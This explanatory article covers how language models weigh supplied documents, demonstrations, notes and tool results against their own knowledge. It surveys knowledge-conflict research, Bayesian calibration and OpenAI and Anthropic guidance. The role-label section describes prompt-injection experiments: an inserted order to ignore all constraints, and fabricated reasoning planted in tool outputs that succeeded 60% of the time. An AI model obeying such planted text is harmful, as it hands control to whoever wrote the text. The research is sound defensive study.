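# How much an AI should defer to supplied reference material over its own evidence

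## What the material is and how a model comes to disagree with it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, and chatbots, search assistants and coding agents all run on such models. The people and software that use a model usually supply reference material along with their question, such as web pages, worked examples, project notes or the log of an earlier job. This material sometimes contradicts the answer the model would have given without it. Deference is how far the model then relies on the material. Over-deference means following wrong material when the model's own answer was right, and under-deference means keeping a wrong answer when the material was right.

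### Two sources, one prediction

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well how passages from a very large body of text continue. In the process, the weights come to encode many facts. The standard term for these stored facts is parametric knowledge, as in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), though researchers often just say "memory". This knowledge doesn't change after training ends unless the developers train the model further or edit it.

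The context is all the text available to a model when it produces an answer: the instructions, the question, any supplied material, and any part of the answer it has already written. It changes with every request.

Both sources feed a single calculation. The model takes the context as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

P(next token | context, weights)

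Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, that a model directly outputs only this distribution. Software picks a token from it, usually with some randomness, adds the token to the context and runs the calculation again.

If a model whose training text ended in early 2024 is asked who the British prime minister is, with no other text supplied, it will put most of the probability on "Rishi". If a newspaper report of the July 2024 election precedes the question, the same calculation may put most of it on "Keir". Any weighing of the remembered name against the printed one happens within that calculation, as a by-product of training, rather than in a separate step that someone programmed.

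A model's own evidence includes its parametric knowledge, what it works out by reasoning, and what it observes through tools or images. Reasoning and tool results also enter the context as text, so "context" and "own evidence" overlap. The relevant comparison is therefore between a given document and everything else the model has.

### Kinds of supplied material

The most familiar kind is the retrieved document. In retrieval-augmented generation, software uses the user's question to search the web or a private collection, pastes the best-matching passages into the context, and then asks the model for an answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a test of how models handle such passages, explains that retrieval is used because a model alone cannot answer questions about recent events or information closed to the public. By 2024 most commercial chatbots worked this way, including ChatGPT,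 which used Bing, and Gemini, which used Google Search.

A demonstration is a worked example that shows the model how to answer. A company might write a prompt with three customer complaints, each already assigned to a department, followed by a fourth for the model to assign. Engineers call a prompt with several demonstrations a few-shot prompt. Demonstrations usually don't state a rule. They work because a model tends to continue patterns it finds in the context, which can include a mistake that all the examples share.

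Instruction files and notes are written to be reused. A software team may keep a file on how to build and test its program, and a model may leave notes for a later session. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers systems that store two kinds of such text, a memory of facts about the user and a set of "skills", which are files describing procedures. This kind of memory is text that software inserts into the context, separate from parametric knowledge.

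An agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, adds to its own context as it works. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains the loop. The model writes a call to a tool, the tool's response is added to the end of the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation, until it ends its turn. Each action thus becomes material for the next one, and an early mistake stays in the context unless something removes it. The whole record of actions, observations and results is called a trajectory. Some systems store trajectories from finished tasks and insert one into the context when a similar task comes up.

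### Three types of conflict

Supplied text often doesn't conflict with what a model already knows. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, classify supplied text by whether it supports, complements, conflicts with or is irrelevant to the model's parametric knowledge (what the model already encodes). Even irrelevant text can change an answer. On questions accompanied by irrelevant passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "unknown" 50.38% of the time under a neutral prompt, but only 13.46% of the time when the prompt told it to trust its own knowledge. In many of those cases, then, the model could produce an answer but didn't do so under the neutral prompt.

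Most researchers sort outright disagreement into the three types defined by Xu and colleagues. A museum's closing time can illustrate all three.

A **context-memory conflict** occurs when the context contradicts what the model learned in training, as when the training text gave the closing time as five o'clock and a web page in the context gives six. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts mainly to outdated parametric knowledge, which they call temporal misalignment, and to misinformation in the context. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, also lists updated information as a prevalent cause.

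In an **inter-context conflict**, supplied passages disagree with each other. A search may return two pages about the museum, one giving five o'clock and the other six, perhaps because one predates a change of hours. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides these conflicts into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Some can arise without any error, as when one page places the museum in France and another places it in Paris. The paper tested seven models on 5,781 items and found shortcomings in all of them, along with a consistent bias towards evidence that came earlier in the context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* also classes a conflict between an agent's stored memory and its skill files as inter-context.

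In **intra-memory conflict**, a model's memory contradicts itself, without any supplied document. For example, the model might answer "five" when one visitor asks when a museum closes, and "six" when another asks how late they can visit. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes such inconsistencies mainly to contradictions in the training data. Xu and colleagues also point to the randomness in picking tokens and the side effects of editing a model's weights. They cite a 2023 test by Zhao and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to reworded commonsense questions 13% of the time.

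The question of deference is clearest when the context disagrees with the model's memory. "Knowledge conflict" without a qualifier usually means this kind of disagreement, extended to include the rest of the model's own evidence. The other two types of conflict complicate the question. If two passages in the context contradict each other, an instruction to follow the context does not settle which one to follow. If the model's parametric knowledge is inconsistent, the model has little to weigh against a document, and the answer it would have given without the document may depend on how the question was worded.

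### Why neither source can always prevail

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model in response to search queries, for all users in the United States. Within days people were sharing absurd ones. Fortune (2024) reported that the system replied to a query about eating rocks that "eating the right rocks can be good for you" because of the minerals in them. It also advised a cook whose cheese was sliding off a pizza to add a little non-toxic glue to the sauce.

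*AI Overviews*, a blog post that Google published after the episode, explains where the answers came from. The company had built the feature to show only information that top web results backed up. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and almost no serious pages discussed it, a gap that search engineers call a data void. One of the few pages on the question was satire, apparently from the Onion, which a geological software company had republished on its website. The system summarised that page and linked to it. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google then made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and user-written content. But 9to5Google later reported that asking how much glue to add to pizza brought up the advice again, this time drawn from news articles about the original mistake.

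These look like plain cases of over-deference, since a 2024 language model would very probably have advised against eating rocks if asked without a web page to draw on. This is an inference, because Google did not publish what its model answered without the pages. Wu and colleagues cite the episode to argue that better document filtering cannot fully solve the problem, and that a model also has to judge between a document and its own knowledge.

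A model that always trusted its parametric knowledge over a supplied document would get the question about the prime minister wrong. The newspaper is right in that case and the model is out of date, so it would name the wrong person for as long as anyone used it. Retrieval exists largely for questions of this kind. Always following the document would correct that answer, but the model would then get the question about rocks wrong, which it could have answered correctly from memory.

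Tests can have the same problem. Wu and colleagues note that a model that ignored every document would get full marks on a benchmark made up only of wrong documents. Their benchmark therefore also includes questions where the document is right and the model is wrong. On questions where the model was right and the document was wrong, the six models tested still gave the document's answer 31% to 63% of the time.

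Models do not reliably defer to supplied material on the facts where they should. Augenstein describes experiments with DynamicQA, a set of questions about facts that are static, change over time or are disputed. The researchers gave models a context that contradicted their parametric knowledge and measured how far the distribution over answers shifted. Models updated most readily on static facts and were least likely to update on facts that change regularly. Users need close to the opposite, because a new document about who holds an office deserves more weight as the model ages, whereas a document that contradicts a static fact is more likely to be mistaken.

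Xu and colleagues conclude that a model should not blindly follow either the supplied material or its own knowledge. They add that many proposed remedies conflict, because some assume the model is outdated and others assume the document is false. Some researchers prefer that the model present both answers and let the user choose. The task also matters, since someone who asks for a summary of a satirical article wants what the article contains, true or not. A sound policy has to depend on how reliable the material is, how strong the model's own evidence is and what the user asked for.

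### Role labels

The source of a piece of text is one clue to its reliability. Chat systems record the source with role labels, and the *Model Spec* defines a role as the source of a message. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs the model has called. Other companies use similar labels, though the developer often writes the system message.

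The labels also rank instructions. System messages override developer messages, which override user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority by default, so a model should not treat an instruction hidden in a web page as binding unless someone with authority has delegated authority to it. This ranking does not settle which factual statements to believe. A thermometer reading in a tool message has no authority, but it may still be the best available evidence about the temperature. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* that clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

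The role labels only roughly indicate where text came from. Applications also use the user role for whatever data they want to provide, so a retrieved document can have the same label as the person's question. Developers can also insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, so an "earlier step" under the assistant label may be someone else's work.

Models also read the labels imperfectly. Software joins all the messages into one long prompt, in which only a few marker tokens separate one role from the next. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. When they swapped the contents of the two roles, the model's outputs stayed largely the same, which suggests that it was relying on the type of task rather than the label. The model also relied on position.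 It gave special standing only to the text nearest the start, so placing a few general sentences ahead of the key instruction cut its success against one attack from 100% to below 50%.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted an order to ignore all constraints, sometimes in the user message and sometimes in the system message. A model that tracked roles should have given the order more weight in the system message. The original GPT-3.5 did so to some extent, refusing 100% of requests when the order was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. A version fine-tuned to respect the ranking of roles refused 99.8% and 99.2%, respectively. It had apparently learned to react to the order's wording in either message.

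*Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models on conflicts between system and user instructions and found that none reliably prioritized the system instructions. On average, GPT-4o followed the higher-priority instruction in 40.8% of responses, and Llama-70B in 16.4%. Both models are old, but the weakness persists in some form in newer ones. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* finds that models infer the source of a text more from its style than from its label. Its researchers fabricated reasoning in the style of a model's own and planted it in user prompts and tool outputs. Models treated it as their own thinking, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models. Notes and stored trajectories often have the same style because a model wrote many of them, so models may give them more weight than their label warrants.

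## What well-calibrated deference would require

Calibrated deference means relying on supplied material to a degree that depends on how reliable the source is, how strong the model's own evidence is, and what the user's purpose is. Probability theory handles the first two fairly exactly, but the user's purpose is harder to quantify.

### How far a document should move a belief

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model leans towards A, and a document in its context gives B. "Belief" here means the probability that the model puts on an answer, and S stands for the fact that the document gives B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, sets the belief in B that the model should have after reading the document (the vertical bar means "given"):

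P(B | S) = P(S | B) × P(B) / P(S)

The matching line for A is:

P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) / P(S)

Dividing one line by the other cancels P(S), the overall chance of meeting such a document, which would be hard to estimate. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

P(B | S) / P(A | S) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(S | B) / P(S | A)]

The left side is the odds of B against A after reading. The right side multiplies the odds before reading by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the source would give B if B were true than if B were false. The corresponding probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

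Suppose that before reading anything, the model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3, so the odds of B are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A good source gives B 90% of the time when B is true and 5% of the time when it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds to about 7.7 and the probability of B to about 0.89, so the model should switch to B. A poor source gives B 60% of the time when B is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Its ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds to about 0.64 and the probability to about 0.39, so the model should keep A, but with less confidence than before. In this example, a source needs a ratio above 7/3, or about 2.3, to change the answer.

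If three poor sources make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and the belief in B rises to about 0.59. Three copies of one poor source leave it at 0.39, the same as one copy. After reading one copy, the model should expect the others to give B whether or not B is true, so each further copy has a ratio of 1. The philosopher Alvin Goldman likewise argued in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that followers who repeat whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's word. The news articles that repeated Google's advice about glue on pizza were copies of this kind. A model's memory can also be a copy, if its training text included the page it is now reading.

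The starting belief matters as much as the source. If the model had given B a probability of only 0.01, the good source would have raised it to about 0.15, and the model should have kept A. A model with basic knowledge of geology and medicine is in roughly this position when its reference material includes advice to eat rocks.

In practice, nobody gives the model a source's error rates. David Hume argued in 1748 that people trust testimony because experience has taught them how often reports match the facts. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that trust comes before this experience, and that people may reasonably believe what others tell them until they find a reason not to. An anonymous web page has no track record, so a model that follows Hume has to judge it by how often pages of that kind are right. Reid's default suits a colleague's memo better than the results of an open web search, because anyone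 can publish a page in the hope that a model will retrieve it.

### Which mistakes count

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, sort cases by whether the context's answer is right and whether the model's answer without the context is right. Over-deference and under-deference each belong to one kind of case:

- The rate of over-deference is the share of cases with a wrong document and a right answer of the model's own in which the model gives the document's answer.
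- The rate of under-deference is the share of cases with a right document and a wrong answer of the model's own in which the model keeps its answer.

Choosing between the model's own answer and the reference's affects accuracy only when exactly one of them is right. If both are wrong, declining to answer can still help.

A single mistake of either kind doesn't show that a model is badly calibrated. A belief of 0.89 leaves an 11% chance that the document is wrong, so even a perfect reasoner who follows a hundred such documents will make about eleven mistakes. A model shows poor calibration more clearly when it follows a poor source as readily as a good one, or gives up a well-supported answer as readily as a guess.

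### Reporting, believing and acting

How much a model should defer to a document depends on whether it is deciding what to report, what to believe or what to do. Suppose a tenant supplies a lease that lets the landlord hold the deposit for sixty days, but the model recalls that local law allows thirty. If the tenant asks for a summary of the lease, the model should report sixty days, even if it is right about the law. If the tenant asks how long the landlord may legally hold the money, the lease is weak evidence, because landlords can write unlawful terms. If the tenant wants a letter threatening to sue on day thirty-one, the model should look up the statute first, since its memory of the law may be out of date.

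A model can faithfully summarize a false document without being dishonest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. A model that writes "according to the lease" is asserting only what the lease says. The problem arises when the model presents the document's claim as its own answer, as with Google's advice about eating rocks.

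An AI may also need to check a document before acting on it, even when the document is probably right. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first if the bank details on a bill have changed. Suppose that 95% of such changes are genuine, so the agent should believe the invoice. On a bill of $10,000, paying without asking still carries an expected loss of $500, while asking takes the user perhaps a minute.

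People also work from claims that they don't believe. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this acceptance. A lawyer, for example, bases the defence on the client's innocence, whatever the lawyer privately believes. A model told to "use the sales figures in this spreadsheet" should calculate with those figures even if one looks wrong, and then mention the suspect figure. Silently replacing it with a remembered figure would spoil the calculation for a user who had information the model lacked.

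### What each kind of material is evidence of

A likelihood ratio is always specific to a claim, so the same text can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another.

A demonstration is good evidence of the format its writer wants. Someone who wants answers in uppercase will write examples in uppercase, and other people rarely will. A demonstration is much weaker evidence that its facts are true, because people often invent or rush the content of examples. If a sample answer gives SYDNEY as the capital of Australia, the model should copy the uppercase but still answer later questions about Australia correctly.

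Labels are harder to judge. If three example complaints about late parcels are all labelled "billing", the writer may have made a mistake, or the company's billing team may handle refunds for late parcels. A company decides what its labels mean, so its examples can be authoritative about a labelling convention in a way that they can't be about geography. The more consistently the examples depart from the obvious label, the more likely it is that the choice was deliberate.

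A trajectory shows what an agent did, but the chance that those actions worked depends on how the system chooses which runs to store. Suppose half of all runs succeed. If the system keeps every run, a stored run has a 50% chance of being a success, so being stored is no evidence that it worked. If the system keeps 90% of successes and 20% of failures, a success is 4.5 times as likely to be stored as a failure, and a stored run has about an 82% chance of being a success. Even a successful run can include a detour or a lucky mistake, so its success doesn't show that every step was good.

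Notes and instruction files record what their author thought at the time of writing. In *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons to defer to an expert: the expert has more information, or is better at judging what information implies. A maintenance manual may reflect far better judgement about a pump than the model has, but not include the reading the model took a minute ago. Hall's distinction suggests that the model should estimate what the manual's author would conclude given that reading, which may differ from what the author wrote without it.

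Stored memories about a user mix what the user said with what a model inferred. KIberblick reports that OpenAI asks its models to keep the two apart and not to store a one-time request as a lasting preference. A user who asked for a short answer on a busy morning has given little evidence of always wanting short answers.

### Three policies

The simplest policy is to always follow the supplied text. People usually supply a document because they want the model to use it, often for private or recent facts. In *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue for similar reasons that prioritizing external text is more likely to produce accurate answers. The policy is also predictable, so a company that finds a wrong answer in its support chatbot can correct the help page and expect the answer to change. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski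 defends such deference more generally, arguing that if an authority is right more often than a person is, the person will do better by letting the authority's view replace their own reasons than by second-guessing it.

The drawback is that whoever writes the text controls the answer. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects to Zagzebski's view on the grounds that people who have set their own reasons aside have no basis for rejecting an outrageous claim.

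The opposite policy is for the model to rely on its own judgement and use the text only to fill gaps in its knowledge. Huang and colleagues tested a rule like this, in which the model evaluates its own answer and takes the context's only if it judges its own to be wrong. This has an advantage for stable, well-documented facts, because a large model's memory of them draws on many sources and a stranger can't change it by editing a web page. But the rule fails when the model is confidently out of date, as in the prime minister example.

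Huang and colleagues argue that a model should weigh its own knowledge against the supplied context case by case, which they call situated faithfulness. The model should trust its own knowledge when that is correct or the context is unreliable, and rely on the context when its own knowledge is uncertain or the outside evidence is convincing. In the odds formula, this means estimating the likelihood ratio each time, rather than treating it as infinite by always following the document or as 1 by always ignoring it.

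How much there is to gain from weighing depends on the documents. Suppose a model working alone answers 60% of questions correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the documents. The accuracy of each policy is then:

| Policy | 95% of documents right | 50% of documents right |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | 95% | 50% |
| Always keep the model's own answer | 60% | 60% |
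| Choose perfectly between the two | 98% | 80% |

With good documents, perfect weighing beats blind trust by only three points, and no real model weighs perfectly. In that column, the document is right and the model wrong on 38% of questions. A model that wrongly kept its own answer on a tenth of those would lose 3.8 points, more than perfect weighing could gain. This is the most serious practical objection to situated faithfulness. In a well-kept company library, a model with mediocre self-knowledge should probably just follow the documents. On the open web, or wherever someone has a motive to plant falsehoods, the right-hand column is more realistic and weighing helps much more.

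Huang and colleagues pair every question once with a correct context and once with an incorrect one, which corresponds to the right-hand column. Their results also suggest that the better method depends on the model's ability. GPT-4o did better when it reasoned about the conflict, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B did better when a fixed rule compared its confidence in the two answers.

Tests of deference often assume one of these policies without drawing attention to it. Kim and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both create conflicts by having a language model alter a real passage so that the passage gives a different answer. Kim and colleagues assume that external text is always factual, so they mark the planted answer as correct and an answer from memory as an error. Huang and colleagues mark the planted answer as wrong. A model could therefore behave identically in both tests and do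 well in only one. Both conventions are useful because an altered passage can represent either a fact that has changed or a falsehood, but a score means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers intended.

Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer judgement to rules for AI behaviour in general, because rules don't cover every situation. They think clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. All three conditions can hold when a model relies on supplied material. That favours weighing the material against other evidence as the standard for what a model believes, with a few fixed rules around it, such as checking before a large payment however convincing the invoice looks.

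### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's rule about instructions inside supplied material has been fairly stable. The first Model Spec, from 2024, already required models to treat any instructions in quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

The current version, dated 29 October 2026, adds a part called "Consider context carefully", which covers earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. KIberblick quotes its central sentence, which says the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available." The model should weigh the benefit of using a piece of context against the risk that it is stale, misread or meant for a different audience. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption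 or ask. Preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If a user asks how the model used context, it should explain fully and accurately.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the spec was revised because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged and quotes a new passage on disagreement. A model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. This implies that when a user insists on working from a doubtful document, the model should point out the problem and then leave the choice to the user.

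Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details seems open to this complaint, since any careful clerk would stop there. A harder case would be a bill with the usual bank details and a total 8% higher than last month's.

*Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more guidance on how far to believe supplied material. It groups documents, search results and tool results together as inputs that Claude should evaluate with judgement. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of low-quality websites. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside these inputs as information. Anthropic also wants Claude's uncertainty to match the evidence, even where this is in tension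 with an official body's position, so official backing should count as evidence for a claim but not settle it.

Askell and Carlsmith add that Anthropic may issue more specific guidelines, such as guidance on weighing search results that differ in reliability. Their position on disagreement is close to OpenAI's. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.

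Mowshowitz contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. The two companies differ less on how to treat supplied facts, because both ask their models to weigh each case and neither gives a threshold. An engineer could not work out from either company's document whether a model that assigns a probability of 0.39 to the reference material's answer should give a warning. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way.

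### Abstaining and flagging a conflict

When reference material conflicts with a model's own evidence, the model can decline to answer, give both answers with their sources, look for more evidence, or choose one answer and mention the conflict.

Whether a model should answer at all depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither, the model should answer only when the odds that it is right exceed c. In the earlier example, the odds of B were 7.7 after reading the good source and about 1.4 after reading the three independent poor ones. If c is 2, the model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. c might be near zero for a trivia game, but it might be in the hundreds for a drug dose, and then even the good source is not enough.

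Kim and colleagues define when a model should abstain using four cases, based on whether the model knows the answer and whether the external text is informative. In their scheme, the model should abstain only when it doesn't know the answer and the text doesn't help. To find out what a model knew, the researchers asked it each question ten times without any context. They counted the answer as known if the model got it right at least seven times, and as unknown if it never did.

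They then told the models that the context might be unhelpful and that a model could reply "unanswerable" if it didn't know the answer either. When the text was uninformative, Llama-3 70B, an open model from 2024, declined to answer 43.3% of the questions it knew. It apparently treated an unhelpful passage as a sign that it had no answer. This is also a failure of deference, even though the passage contained no wrong answer to follow. The researchers left out questions that a model got right between one and six times in ten. Weighing the document against the model's own knowledge often matters most in those cases, because a moderately reliable document can tip an uncertain model either way.

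Giving both answers suits a user who has information that the model lacks. For example, a user who knows that a price list went out this morning can immediately resolve a conflict that the model could only guess at. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Neeman and colleagues that trains a model to produce one answer from the context and another from memory, although they want the model to settle on one. Two answers without explanation can leave a user worse off than one good one, so the user also needs to know where each came from, how old it is and which one the model rates as more likely to be correct.

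Flagging also has a downside. Askell and Carlsmith list excessive caveats and unnecessary check-ins among the ways a model can fail its users. If a model warns about every small mismatch between a document and its memory, people will learn to skip the warnings, including the one about the bank details. A flag is worth the interruption when the conflict could change what the user does and the user can do something about it. In the lease example, the model needs only one sentence to say that the lease allows sixty days, the legal limit may be thirty, and the tenant should check the current statute before sending the letter.

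## When a document contradicts what the model remembers

Early experiments seemed to disagree about whether a model follows a document or its memory. In 2021, researchers found that models often kept the answers they had learned in training. Two years later, another group found that models almost always gave up such answers. The two groups had written their false documents differently, and later experiments found more conditions that change the outcome. The instructions in the prompt have the largest effect, but the outcome also depends on how believable the document is, how well the model has learned the fact and how many passages agree.

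### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with passages containing the answers, and replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name, date or number, usually of the same kind. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. They gave these passages to T5, an early Google language model they had trained further to answer questions from a passage. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model could still answer "Germany".

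They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, using a measure called the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = trained answers / (trained answers + answers from the altered passage)

Among answers that matched either the document or the trained answer, 29.5% matched the trained answer when the questions came from the model's own training set, but only 1.5% did when the questions were new and their answers had not appeared in training. Much of the reliance on trained answers therefore occurred on questions the model had already seen. A version trained on questions about news articles gave the trained answer more often, up to 75% of the time.

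Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping a name in a passage leaves clues that it was altered. For example, a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument contradicts itself. They therefore had ChatGPT write each false passage from scratch. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites a government website and describes the royal palace there.

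The researchers first had each of eight models answer questions from memory and write down the supporting background. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background, since its memory was evidently not firm. Then they supplied the false passages and let the model choose between its remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". One set of questions, PopQA, covers people, places and creative works. When ChatGPT got two passages on a PopQA question and both backed the new answer, its memorization ratio was 3.7%, meaning it followed the passages in about 96% of the cases in which it took a side. The ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2.

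When Xie and colleagues gave the same three models passages with swapped names, the models often kept the answers they remembered. Because both tests used the same models, this is good evidence that the coherence of the passage made the difference. The high rate of following coherent passages is not purely an error rate, though, because the researchers also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory.

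The size of the contrast has become muddled in retelling. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the 2021 experiment and followed it about 96% of the time in the later one. The second number matches ChatGPT's result, but the first appears to be a mix-up. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) gives 47% as the share of 2021 answers that came from the altered passage, with 17% coming from training and the rest matching neither. On the common scale, that is a memorization ratio of 27% against ChatGPT's 3.7%, a gap about half as wide as the usual figures suggest.

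### Several passages at once

Search systems normally supply more than one passage. Chen and colleagues repeated the name-swapping experiment with a model called Fusion-in-Decoder, which can read 100 passages for each question. When they altered the answer in every passage, the memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 8.5% on a set of trivia questions.

Jeripity Venkata takes this to mean that a large volume of evidence overwhelms memory, but the detailed figures point more towards how the model was trained. A model trained on 100 passages per question but then given a single altered passage had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 14.1% for a model trained on a single passage per question. The training passages contained the answer 88.7% of the time for the first model and 48.5% of the time for the second, so the first had apparently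 learned that the answer is usually in the documents. Longpre and colleagues had already found that the worse the passages were during training, the more often the model ignored a passage later.

Memory matters more when the passages disagree. Chen and colleagues found that models then tend to give the answer that matches what they learned in training. Xie and colleagues measured this tendency, which they call confirmation bias. GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA was 8.9% when no passage supported its remembered answer, 65.4% with one passage on each side, and 50.3% when two passages out of three opposed the remembered answer. In the one-against-one test, the model had written the supporting passage from memory, so the passage contained no new evidence, although the model could not detect this.

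Models also follow the majority of the passages they are given. ChatGPT's ratio rose from 30.0% when one passage in three supported its memory to 86.2% when two in three did. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the source of a passage can counteract this. They gave 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) contradictory passages attributed to invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. If the repeats are only copies, this clearly departs from calibrated deference. It also lets anyone who can publish the same falsehood on several pages easily influence an answer.

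### Confidence and plausibility

ClashEval, the test by Wu and colleagues, measured how the outcome depends on the model's confidence in its own answer and on how far the document departs from that answer. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Wu and colleagues altered each answer by graded amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. A name like Bob Green became "Rob Greene" in the mildest version, "Bilgorn Grevalle" in a stronger one and "Blob Lawnface" in an absurd one.

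The further the altered answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. This protects users from absurd errors more than from subtle ones. The model is more likely to reject a document that gives ten times the correct drug dose than one that gives one and a half times, though either could harm a patient.

Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. For every 10 percentage points of additional probability, the model took the document's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. This is the right direction, but the effect is small. When a model's probability for its own answer rises from 10% to 90%, the odds in favour of that answer grow 81-fold, yet at the measured rates the model would follow the document only 8 to 36 points less often. Such a weak response would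 make sense only if documents were almost always right.

On simple factual questions, these six models from 2024 were much more prone to defer too much than too little. When the document was right and a model's own answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time, far below the rate at which they gave up right answers for a document's wrong ones.

The models' confidence contained useful information that they didn't fully use. Wu and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers with and without the document, ranked its confidence in each against its usual confidence in that condition, and kept the answer that ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but under-deference, which had been rare, became about four times as common.

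### Newer models and the "three regimes"

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies had mixed up three situations, or "regimes". In the first, a model sees one document and nothing brings up its own answer, so the outcome depends on the quality of the document. In the second, the model's answer and the document are both present, and the outcome depends most on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

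The experiment used 450 questions from PopQA, divided equally into obscure, middling and well-known subjects by their Wikipedia page views. Five models answered them in four ways:

- with no other text
- after a single false sentence
- after a message that reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence
- in a two-turn conversation, where the model's own answer appeared as its earlier reply before the false sentence arrived

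A follow-up used 100 of the questions to compare an instruction to answer only from the document with an instruction to use the model's own knowledge, which included a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own reply | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
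| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. Models instructed to use only the document followed the false sentence essentially every time. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. The three commercial models obeyed this second instruction much better than DeepSeek and Llama, whose weights are public.

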